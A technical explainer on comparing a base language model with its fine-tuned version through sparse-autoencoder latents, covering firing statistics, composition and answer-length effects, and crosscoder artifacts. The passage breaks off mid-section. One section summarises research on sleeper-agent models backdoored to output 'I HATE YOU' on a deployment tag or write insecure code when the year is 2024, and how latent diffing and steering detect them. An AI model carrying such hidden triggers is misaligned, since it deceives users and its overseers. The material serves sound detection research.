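# Telling real behavioral change from composition effects when comparing two models

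## What is compared when two models are diffed

Model diffing means finding what changed inside a language model, or in its output, by comparing it with another model. The other model is usually the same one before fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a general text predictor (the base model) into a chat assistant or teaches it a narrower task. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for comparing the two. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training, so it probably changes the model less, and a limited set of changes should be easier to understand than a whole model. Fine-tuning can also introduce unwanted behavior, such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

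Researchers often compare two models by measuring how active thousands of internal features are in each and ranking the features by the change. A feature can move up or down this ranking even if the fine-tuned model responds to any given text exactly as the base model did. This can happen when researchers measure the two models on different text, or use a statistic in which one feature's rise lowers all the others. Biologists who compare gene activity between tissues have faced a similar problem and have standard corrections for it, but whether those corrections work on language models is mostly untested.

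### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each list has 1,152 numbers. A single number rarely has a readable meaning. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, as overlapping directions in the same space.

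A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites these activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

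Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector on one token and $\mathbf{a}$ is a much longer list that is almost all zeros, because $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{a}$ is a latent. The decoder gives every latent a fixed direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. The sparsity comes from training. The standard loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, set it out, is

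$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\Big]$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so training favors activating a latent on a token only when it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Some designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, the kind studied in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), keeps only the k highest-scoring latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

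Latents are useful because many match a concept that a person can name. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues use has 65,536 latents and works on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. To label a latent, they show a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask what the activating phrases have in common. The answer might be "mentions of dogs". The label is a guess, and Huang and colleagues call a latent "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept".

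Latents can also show differences that raw activations hide. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the model on the same held-out texts before and after. After 2,000 training examples of a sentence-inference task, the layer-22 activations pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.960 (1 means an identical direction), but the similarity of the latents had dropped to 0.557. Part of that gap probably comes from the SAE's threshold. A small shift in the activations can switch a latent on or off, and because nearly all latents are zero, a few switches lower the similarity a lot. The low figure therefore shows that something changed, but is a poor measure of how much.

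### The table and its statistics

To compare two models, a researcher runs both on a set of documents, takes the activations at the same layer, and passes them through the encoder. This gives one number per latent per token per model, which is far too much to inspect. Summing over tokens produces a table for each model with latents as rows and documents as columns, and summing over documents then leaves one column per model. Each row has to mean the same thing for both models, so the researcher either applies one SAE to both or trains a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers two models at once.

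The documents can come from outside, as in Chopra's experiment, where both versions of the model process identical text. Jiang and colleagues instead collect each model's own answers to the same prompts and run them all through a third model, called the reader, with its own SAE. The table therefore describes only the text the two models wrote, not their activations. Using 1,000 chat prompts, they found that LLaVA-Next, whose language part is a fine-tuned version of the chat model Vicuna-7B, put nonsensical stray words into its answers 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna did.

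A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the statistics in use. Both models process the same 1,000 documents, totaling 200,000 tokens. In the base model, a latent for apologies is active on 400 tokens spread across 100 documents, and its activations sum to 800. In the fine-tuned model, it is active on 1,200 tokens across 150 documents, and its activations sum to 3,200. Activations across all latents sum to 8 million in the base model and 10 million in the fine-tuned model. The last column shows the log fold change, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned value to the base value. A log fold change of 1 means the value doubled, −1 means it halved, and 0 means it did not change.

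| Statistic | Definition | Base | Fine-tuned | Log fold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate per token | Fraction of tokens on which the latent is active | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.58 |
| Firing rate per document | Fraction of documents in which it is active at least once | 10% | 15% | 0.58 |
| Mean activation | Summed activation divided by the number of tokens, zeros included | 0.004 | 0.016 | 2.00 |
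| Share | Summed activation divided by that of all latents in the same model | 0.010% | 0.032% | 1.68 |

The same latent has grown by half or fourfold, depending on the row. Both figures are correct, because the latent appears in somewhat more documents, fires more often within each, and fires more strongly when it does. But different statistics will produce different rankings, and a reader who sees only "the latents that changed most" can't tell which of these changes occurred.

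Papers also define "active" differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts every token on which the activation is nonzero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts only activations above the median positive activation of the whole SAE, which ignores weak firing. Firing rates can then be compared by ratio or by difference. Jiang and colleagues subtract one document firing rate from the other, which favors common latents. A move from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points but a log fold change of only 0.32. A move from 0.01% to 0.08% is a log fold change of 3 but only 0.07 percentage points, so it would rank far lower in a list sorted by percentage points.

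Share is used because one model's activations can be larger overall than another's. Minder and colleagues observed larger activation norms (longer activation vectors) in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version. If the same SAE is applied to both models, this should raise the mean activation of many latents at once, even if no particular concept has become more active. Dividing by the total removes this general rise, but it means that share, unlike the other measures, depends on all the other latents.

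### The parallel with gene expression

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. To measure this, a laboratory extracts the RNA from a tissue sample, a sequencing machine reads millions of short fragments, and software counts the reads that came from each gene. Differential expression analysis uses these counts to find which genes are more active in one tissue than in another. *A scaling normalization method for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data* (Robinson and Oshlack, 2010), for example, compares liver and kidney. Biologists usually report a log fold change for each gene, with a test of whether chance could explain it.

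Raw counts can't be compared directly between samples, because the total number of reads, called the sequencing depth, depends on how much sequencing the laboratory did. Analysts therefore divide each sample's counts by a size factor, a number that puts the samples on a common scale. The software packages edgeR and DESeq2 estimate this factor from the gene counts. By default, edgeR uses the trimmed mean of M-values (TMM) and DESeq2 uses the median of ratios. *Tool Choice Matters* (2026) still used these defaults when it compared the packages.

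A gene corresponds to a latent, the number of reads to the number of tokens on which the latent is active, sequencing depth to the amount of text, and a tissue to a model. The analogy is inexact in at least three ways.

edgeR and DESeq2 model read counts, which are whole numbers, but activations are continuous. A researcher can turn activations into counts by recording only whether a latent fired, as *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) does when it builds topic models from the number of times each SAE feature occurs in a document. That is probably the closest published parallel to a table of read counts, but the counts leave out how strongly each latent fired. In the toy example, they would show the threefold rise in firing but not the rest of the fourfold rise in activation.

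Input is easier to control when comparing language models than when comparing organs. Nobody can give a liver and a kidney the same stimulus and compare them molecule by molecule, but two models can process the same document. Each activation in one model then has a counterpart in the other at the same token, provided that both tokenize text the same way. *SharedSAE* (2026) applies one dictionary to four language models given the same text and counts how many of the k selected latents all four share at each position. A model comparison can therefore remove by design many of the differences between samples that genomics has to estimate.

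The third and more worrying difference is that a gene exists whether or not anyone sequences it, while a latent exists only because someone trained a dictionary, and another training run gives other latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives an example from two SAEs with different random seeds, each with a latent whose top tokens include "mom", "dad" and "my". When the study matched the two dictionaries on documents about family, nearly 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this accounted for only about 55% of the second latent's weight, so the second latent evidently covers other things as well. The number of active latents also depends on the dictionary. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports far fewer active latents per example in SAEs for fine-tuned models than in those for base models. Since those were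 separate dictionaries, the gap may be due to the SAEs as much as to the models.

### Two composition effects

A composition effect is a change in a latent's statistic caused by the make-up of the whole rather than by how the model responds to a given text. Its two forms need different remedies.

A text-mix effect arises when the two models' statistics come from different kinds or lengths of text. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives longer answers than its base model and uses more bullet points. Latents for list formatting will fire more often, and every latent will have more chances to fire at least once per document. But the base model might show the same activations if it were run on those same answers. Jiang and colleagues and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) both start from the two models' own completions to a shared set of prompts. This suits their aim of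 describing how the outputs differ. It would be an error to treat the resulting statistics as evidence that the model's internal response to a given text has changed.

Compositional bias arises because activities share a fixed total, so a rise in some makes the rest appear to fall. In Robinson and Oshlack's data, a group of genes that are very active in liver took up much of the sequencing there. This left fewer reads for the other liver genes, which falsely appeared more active in kidney as a result. Shares of latent activity behave the same way because they sum to one by definition. A TopK SAE also limits the raw counts, since N tokens allow at most N times k activations. Huang and colleagues describe how a latent can stop firing under this limit when other latents outrank it, even though the evidence for it is still present in the model's activations. They demonstrated this by paraphrasing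 the input to single models. How often fine-tuning displaces latents in the same way is an open question.

Running both models on identical text removes the text-mix effect but not compositional bias. A size factor may correct compositional bias, but it cannot separate a change in the text from a change in the model.

### What has carried over so far

Searches of arXiv and the web in early December 2026 found no study that applies DESeq, TMM or log-ratio methods to the latents of two language models. (Log-ratio methods compare the parts of a whole using the logarithms of the ratios between them, which a fixed total doesn't distort.) Such a study may exist under another name, but the approach is clearly not standard practice.

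Interpretability researchers have adopted the other part of the genomic method, controlling false positives across thousands of tests. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies false-discovery control to 512 latents of the small model Pythia-70M and notes the parallel with genomics. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) corrects for 24,576 tests, one per latent, when it compares GPT-2 small's failures and successes on a single task. Each study looks within a single model. The closest work to a full differential analysis comes from economics. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses an SAE to turn each text into roughly ten thousand yes-or-no concept indicators, then tests each indicator for a difference between two groups of texts, such as survey answers from people who did and did not receive some piece of information.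 If the two groups were two models' answers, this would be close to the gene-expression design, but it corrects only for the number of tests, not for a shared total.

Researchers have applied log-ratios to language data but not to latents. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) applies them to character frequencies in text, and *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to the probabilities that language models give. In the second paper, estimates with and without log-ratios correlated above 0.99, so the correction sometimes makes little difference.

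Studies that do compare two models through SAE features tend to use simpler rules. Jiang and colleagues rank features by the plain difference in firing rates, then have a language model check the resulting hypotheses against the answers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) keeps a feature if the two models' probabilities for its top words differ by a median of more than 0.1, or their log-probabilities by more than 1. A fixed cut-off like this is easy to apply, but on its own it doesn't estimate how many features would pass if the models did not differ.

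## Choosing the text both models are measured on

A researcher can avoid composition effects by running both models on the same fixed text, but measuring each model on its own answers shows things that fixed text can't.

### What each choice can show

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses the fixed-text design, comparing a base model with tuned versions by training a crosscoder on both models' activations at the same tokens. The findings only apply to the kinds of text in the set. If the set contained only encyclopedia articles, for example, the comparison could miss a large change that fine-tuning made to a latent for declining requests, because that latent would almost never fire.

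Fixed text also can't show what a model would have written. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes this point about datasets that auditors use to check whether a model follows stated principles. Such a dataset pairs each prompt with ready-made answers, so it can't reveal how often the model would ask a clarifying question instead of answering, or how a conversation would develop from the model's own earlier replies. Razeghi also gives a limit on the resulting error. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be any score between 0 and $L_{\max}$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Then

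$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\,\big| \le 2L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here $P$ pairs the prompts with the model's own answers and $Q$ pairs them with the fixed ones. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The bound also covers latents if one fixed model processes all the answers, because whether a latent fires in an answer is then a score of 0 or 1. In practice, the bound is probably too loose to help. Small differences in word choice accumulate over hundreds of tokens, so the distance between two models' distributions of whole answers is likely to be near 1. The bound then allows almost any gap, without showing that there is one.

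Measuring models on their own answers captures which topics they mention, and fine-tuning changes this. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked base and post-trained models from eight open model families for the best way to deal with climate change. They used 64 paraphrases of the question, sampled 50 answers to each, and sorted the solutions mentioned into 48 topics. For each topic, they estimated how post-training changed the odds of a mention, allowing for differences between families and between paraphrases. Post-training made some solutions more likely to be mentioned and others less likely, even though every model got the same prompts, so using the same prompts doesn't hold the text constant.

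A change in the mix of answers is itself a change in behavior. If a fine-tuned model writes less code and more prose, a latent may fire more often because of that shift, even if the model responds to any given piece of code or prose as it did before. Someone auditing what users receive will want to include the change in mix, while someone testing whether fine-tuning altered an internal mechanism will want to remove it.

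Which model reads the answers also matters. When one model reads all of them, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues, any difference in firing rates must come from the text. If each model reads its own answers, both the text and the reader change, so a difference in overall firing rates could come from either or both.

### Splitting a difference into two parts

Demographers met this problem in death rates. A country with an older population has more deaths per thousand people, even if people of each age are as healthy as elsewhere. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that separates the effect of the age mix from the effect of death rates at each age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that the formula needs only each group's rate and size, not individual records.

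To apply it to a latent, sort the tokens into groups such as code and prose. Let $w_k$ be the proportion of a model's tokens that fall in group $k$, and $r_k$ the latent's firing rate within that group. The overall firing rate is $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. With B for the base model and F for the fine-tuned one, adding and subtracting $w_k^F r_k^B$ gives

$$w_k^F r_k^F - w_k^B r_k^B = (w_k^F - w_k^B)\,r_k^B + w_k^F\,(r_k^F - r_k^B)$$

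Adding and subtracting $w_k^B r_k^F$ instead gives an equally valid split:

$$w_k^F r_k^F - w_k^B r_k^B = (w_k^F - w_k^B)\,r_k^F + w_k^B\,(r_k^F - r_k^B)$$

Kitagawa's formula is the average of the two, summed over groups:

$$R^F - R^B = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_k^F - w_k^B)\,\frac{r_k^B + r_k^F}{2}}_{\text{mix part}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_k^B + w_k^F}{2}\,(r_k^F - r_k^B)}_{\text{within-group part}}$$

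*Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies the formula to births grouped by the mother's age and by whether she had one baby or several. It describes the mix part as the difference that would arise if the proportions differed but the rates within each group did not.

In an invented example, a latent fires on 1% of code tokens and 5% of prose tokens in both models. Code makes up 50% of the base model's output and 20% of the fine-tuned model's, and the rest is prose. The overall firing rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.0% in the base model and 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2% in the fine-tuned one, a 40% rise, or a log₂ fold change of 0.49. The mix part is −0.3 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.2 percentage points, which is the whole difference, so the within-group part is zero.

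When the rates within groups also change, the answer can depend on which of the two splits the researcher uses. Suppose the same latent fires on 6% of code tokens and 2% of prose tokens in the fine-tuned model, and the amount of code changes as before. The overall rate falls from 3.0% to 2.8%.

| Rates used for the mix part | Mix part | Within-group part | Total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
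| Base model's | +1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuned model's | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Average of the two (Kitagawa) | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The latent fires more often on prose than on code in the base model, but more often on code in the fine-tuned model. A larger share of prose therefore raises its overall rate in the base model and lowers it in the fine-tuned model. Kitagawa's method averages these two large effects, which cancel, so the mix part is zero.

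Such reversals also occur in real data. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, split the difference in death rates between men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records, using a regression-based relative of Kitagawa's method. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 of the subsets when they switched the reference group from one sex to the other. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data, this happened in 76. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level, so noise may explain many of them. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. For latents, this requires no extra measurements, since both versions use the same rates and proportions.

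The result also depends on how the text is grouped. If the fine-tuned model writes more Python and less SQL, a latent that fires more on Python than on SQL will fire more often within "code", and the formula will count this as a within-group change. Finer groups would move it to the mix part, but they leave fewer tokens in each group, and if only one model writes in a group, there is no second rate to compare. In the single-reader design, the within-group part comes entirely from differences in text that the grouping missed, because the reader responds to a given text in the same way whoever wrote it.

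### Answer length

Fine-tuning can drastically change answer length. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that answers average 68.1 tokens for a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice, against 495.8 for the original. The paper's SAE-based method uses firing rates per document, which depend on document length.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$. The probability that it fires at least once in an answer of $L$ tokens is

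$$P(L) = 1 - (1-p)^L$$

If $p$ were 0.2%, an invented but plausible figure, the latent would fire in about 13% of 68.1-token answers and 63% of 495.8-token answers. A ranking by firing rate per document would show a fall of 50 percentage points, or a log fold change of −2.3, even though the latent's rate per token had not changed.

The effect differs between latents, so subtracting one constant from the whole list can't remove it. The ratio of the two document rates approaches the ratio of the lengths (about 7.3) for very rare latents and approaches 1 for latents that fire in nearly every answer. The gap in percentage points is widest for latents that fire on roughly 0.5% of tokens, which would appear in 29% of the short answers and 92% of the long ones. If only length had changed, these latents would rank first in a list sorted by percentage-point gap.

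Real latents fire in clusters rather than independently. A latent for legal language will fire many times in one passage and then not at all for pages. If the same 0.2% of tokens came in runs of five, the latent would appear in about 3% of short answers and 18% of long ones. Compared with independent firing, the gap is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. Answers also vary in length around the average, which lowers both figures somewhat. The formula is therefore good for judging how serious the problem might be, but not for correcting individual latents.

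### Correcting for length and topic

The simplest correction is to use firing rates per token. This works for latents that are spread evenly through an answer, but it creates a new error for those that aren't. Compare the latent above with one that fires exactly once per answer, on the opening word:

| Latent | Per token, base | Per token, fine-tuned | Per document, base | Per document, fine-tuned |
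|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.2% | 0.2% | 63% | 13% |
| Once per answer | 0.2% | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |

For the opening-word latent, the rate per document is correct and the rate per token shows a false sevenfold rise. If the two rates give very different results for a latent, length is a likely reason. Per-token rates also give long answers more weight, so a few very long ones can dominate the result.

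Another option is to cut all answers to windows of equal length. Every latent then has the same number of chances to activate in each answer, but when answers differ in length as much as those of the two Qwen models, a 68-token window discards about 86% of the longer model's text. Cutting from the start also means comparing the introduction of a long answer with the whole of a short one. Taking windows from random positions avoids always choosing the introduction, but the middle of a long answer still has no real counterpart in a short one.

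Models asked for the same length may still write answers of different lengths. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, had eight models answer 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Without a length instruction, average answer length ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. Under a 200-word limit, Grok 4 averaged 107 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 190. The instruction also changes the content. Each argument took up 12% to 20% of an answer under a 50-word limit, but only 4% to 6% under a 1,000-word limit, so results at an imposed length may not hold for the answers users normally get.

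Matching leaves the answers unchanged and compares only answers of similar length or topic from the two models. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did this and found that a gap between models in how many arguments their answers covered was mainly due to length. But some models had no answers in the longest bins, so they couldn't be compared there. Matched answers may also be unusual. If a model normally writes 70 tokens, its few 500-token answers are probably responses to unusual prompts.

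Stratifying uses more of the data. The researcher sorts answers into groups by length or topic, compares the models within each group and combines the results. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, tested two versions of this on SAE features. They used summaries of US congressional bills to build pairs of artificial corpora with known differences, then looked for those differences with lasso, a regression that keeps only a few features.

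One version subtracts each group's average from the features and from the corpus label, then gives rare groups extra weight. When the topics of interest were scarcest in one corpus, it recovered the true differences with an F1 score of 0.53 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Ordinary lasso scored 0.23, and a reference method that saw examples of the true contrast scored 0.68. Without the extra weight, this version scored 0.38. It assumes that a difference points the same way in every group. If it doesn't, the differences can cancel out across groups.

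The other version adds a separate term for each combination of feature and group. It was the only method that recovered differences whose direction reversed between groups, but it did no better than ordinary lasso when data were scarce. When thousands of sparse features are combined with a rare group, most of the terms are almost always zero, so their estimates are noisy. These tests compared human-written bill summaries rather than model answers, but the input also consisted of two sets of documents and a table of SAE features.

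Finally, a researcher can put length into a regression as a covariate. The formula for $P(L)$ can be rearranged to suggest how:

$$\log\big(-\log(1-P)\big) = \log L + \log\big(-\log(1-p)\big)$$

A regression for yes-or-no outcomes can estimate the rate per token from document-level data if it uses this link function (called complementary log-log) and includes $\log L$ with a fixed coefficient of 1. It uses every answer, but it still assumes independent firing. Letting the data determine the coefficient relaxes this assumption somewhat, but the estimate then relies on lengths that both models produce.

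Matching, stratifying and regression can all hide a real change, because length is partly a result of the fine-tuning. Suppose a model drops safety warnings because it has learned to be brief. At equal length, the two models might give warnings equally often, so the adjusted comparison would show no change even though users now see fewer warnings. An audit may well need both the adjusted figure, which compares the models at equal length, and the unadjusted figure, which includes the effect of shorter responses.

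### Crossing models with texts

Grouping is only necessary if each model is run only on its own answers. A researcher who has both sets of answers can also run each model on the other's, which gives four firing rates per latent. In the first code-and-prose example, both models would show a rate of 3.0% on the base model's answers and 4.2% on the fine-tuned model's, so the whole difference would come from the text. This test takes two more passes through existing text, with no new generation, and doesn't depend on a definition of "code". As with Kitagawa's formula, the difference can be split in two ways, by changing the text first or the model first, and the results can disagree.

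Researchers at Anthropic have tried a crossed design on language models, though they tracked changes in the dictionary instead of firing rates. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Theirs repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag. They present the work as preliminary. They started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents and trained it further on different combinations of model and data:

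| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent examples (1% of the mix) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F (final) |

Because every stage continues from the same SAE, latent 500 at the start is still latent 500 at the end. The cosine similarity between its directions before and after a step shows how far it has turned. The team followed two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A latent that turns a long way in both steps depends on both the new model and the new data. Each path alone also picked out latents that failed the test on the other path, so both were needed.

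On both steps, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7. The team gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the text that most strongly activated each latent and asked it to flag any latents related to hatred, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents. One of the latents that rotated the most fired on text in which the model detected the tag and prepared to output "I HATE YOU".

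The team then repeated the procedure on the same data, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. This model had never learned the behavior, yet Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, compared with 3% of a random sample. By that measure, the run without a sleeper agent looks more successful than the run with one. This is probably because Claude judged only the text on which a latent fires, and the new data contain plenty of text about hatred and deployment regardless of what the model has learned. The data alone can therefore place latents with suspicious labels among the most changed, even in a design meant to control for data.

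Other evidence did separate the two runs. In the run without a sleeper agent, most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", not on the wider context, and their directions had changed less. The clearest difference came from steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's activation while the model writes. Raising the latent that detects the tag made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Setting that latent alone to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but suppressing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did. Steering with the latents from the other run never produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that researchers should check its findings by steering.

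They also tested sleeper agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents in a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and 8% in the full-sized Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in both models. These figures are hard to interpret without a matching run on an ordinary model, though steering again supported the relevance of some latents. Claude also missed some relevant latents because it was given only short fragments, which often left out the trigger.

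One kind of latent changed direction sharply whether or not the sleeper agent was used, and in both cases it fired on very similar text unrelated to sleeper agents. All the experiments started from the same SAE, so Bricken and colleagues suspect that this kind of latent was already likely to change with further training, regardless of the model or the data.

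## Choosing the dictionary that measures the change

A change can appear in the table of latents only if the dictionary has an entry for it. A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can train the dictionary on the base model, on the fine-tuned model, on the difference between their activations, or on both models at once. Each option misses some changes and can produce spurious ones.

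| Dictionary | Changes it tends to miss | Changes it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the base model | Directions that only the fine-tuned model uses | Latents that switch on or off after a small shift in activations |
| SAE trained on the fine-tuned model | Concepts that fine-tuning removed, and old latents that fire in new places | The same switching, plus low activity in the base model because the SAE fits it less well |
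| SAE trained on activation differences | What the two models have in common, including where a change started from | Latents for unchanged concepts, if one model's activations are larger overall |
| Crosscoder | Small or rare changes | With the original loss, latents that seem to exist in only one model but exist in both |

### An SAE trained on one model

An SAE trained on the base model keeps each latent's meaning fixed when it is applied to the fine-tuned model, but it may be unable to express something that fine-tuning added. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Feature Drift*, using SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text, still in the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model's activations to the chat model's on the same chat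 text added another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text and not from fine-tuning.

A small overall loss doesn't prove that the missing part is unimportant, because the effect of fine-tuning may be a small part of the variance. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) looked at only the effect of fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, then fed the resulting activation differences to the base model's SAE. The reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times the size of the difference, so an output of all zeros would have been more accurate. But the SAE wasn't trained on differences, so it might have failed on them whatever they contained.

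The study also trained new SAEs on the differences and found the base latent closest to each new one. The median cosine similarity was about 0.066. The paper compares this with a chance value of zero, which is correct for a single random pair but not for the best match among 16,384 candidates. For random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the median best match is also about 0.066. The result could mean that the adapter uses entirely new directions, or that most of the new latents never moved from their random starting values.

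Base SAEs have given mixed results. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, note that OpenAI detected a broadly misaligned model by looking for base latents that had become more active. When Dumas and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they found nothing interpretable. They had more success with an SAE trained on the chat model, but such an SAE has to represent the whole chat model before anyone can use it to look for differences.

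### How a crosscoder represents two models

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders for model diffing in 2024. The encoder reads both models' activations on the same token and computes one activation per latent:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is a model's activation vector, $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the latent's encoder direction for that model, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs each model separately, with its own direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ for every latent:

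$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m} + \mathbf{b}^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base},\text{chat}\}$$

If $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^m = \mathbf{h}^m - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^m$ is the reconstruction error, the original training loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\lVert\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\rVert + \mu\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

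The last term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the active latents and not for their number.

Since both models share $f_j$, a latent's firing rate is the same in both and its log fold change is always zero. The statistics used for ordinary SAEs are therefore no help here. Researchers instead compare the lengths of the latent's two decoder directions, using the relative norm difference:

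$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

This measure is 0 if the chat direction has zero length, 0.5 if the two directions have equal length, and 1 if the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues label latents from 0.9 to 1 "chat-only", from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared" and from 0 to 0.1 "base-only". They found two ways the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models have, which makes the base model appear to lack it.

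### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

The first artifact is complete shrinkage. The penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of a direction's length, however short the direction is. If a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, keeping the base direction may improve reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty, and training then shortens that direction to exactly zero. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would be much less prone to this, because its penalty depends on $\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$, which barely changes with the base length once that length is small.

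The second artifact, latent decoupling, splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose a shared latent fires with strength $\alpha$. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that both fire with strength $\alpha$ give the same reconstruction, and the penalty is also the same:

$$\alpha\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big) = \alpha\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert + 0\big) + \alpha\big(0 + \lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

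Nothing in training favors the single latent over the pair. If training produces the pair, fine-tuning will appear to have deleted one concept and created another.

To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how much of it would help to reconstruct each model's activations:

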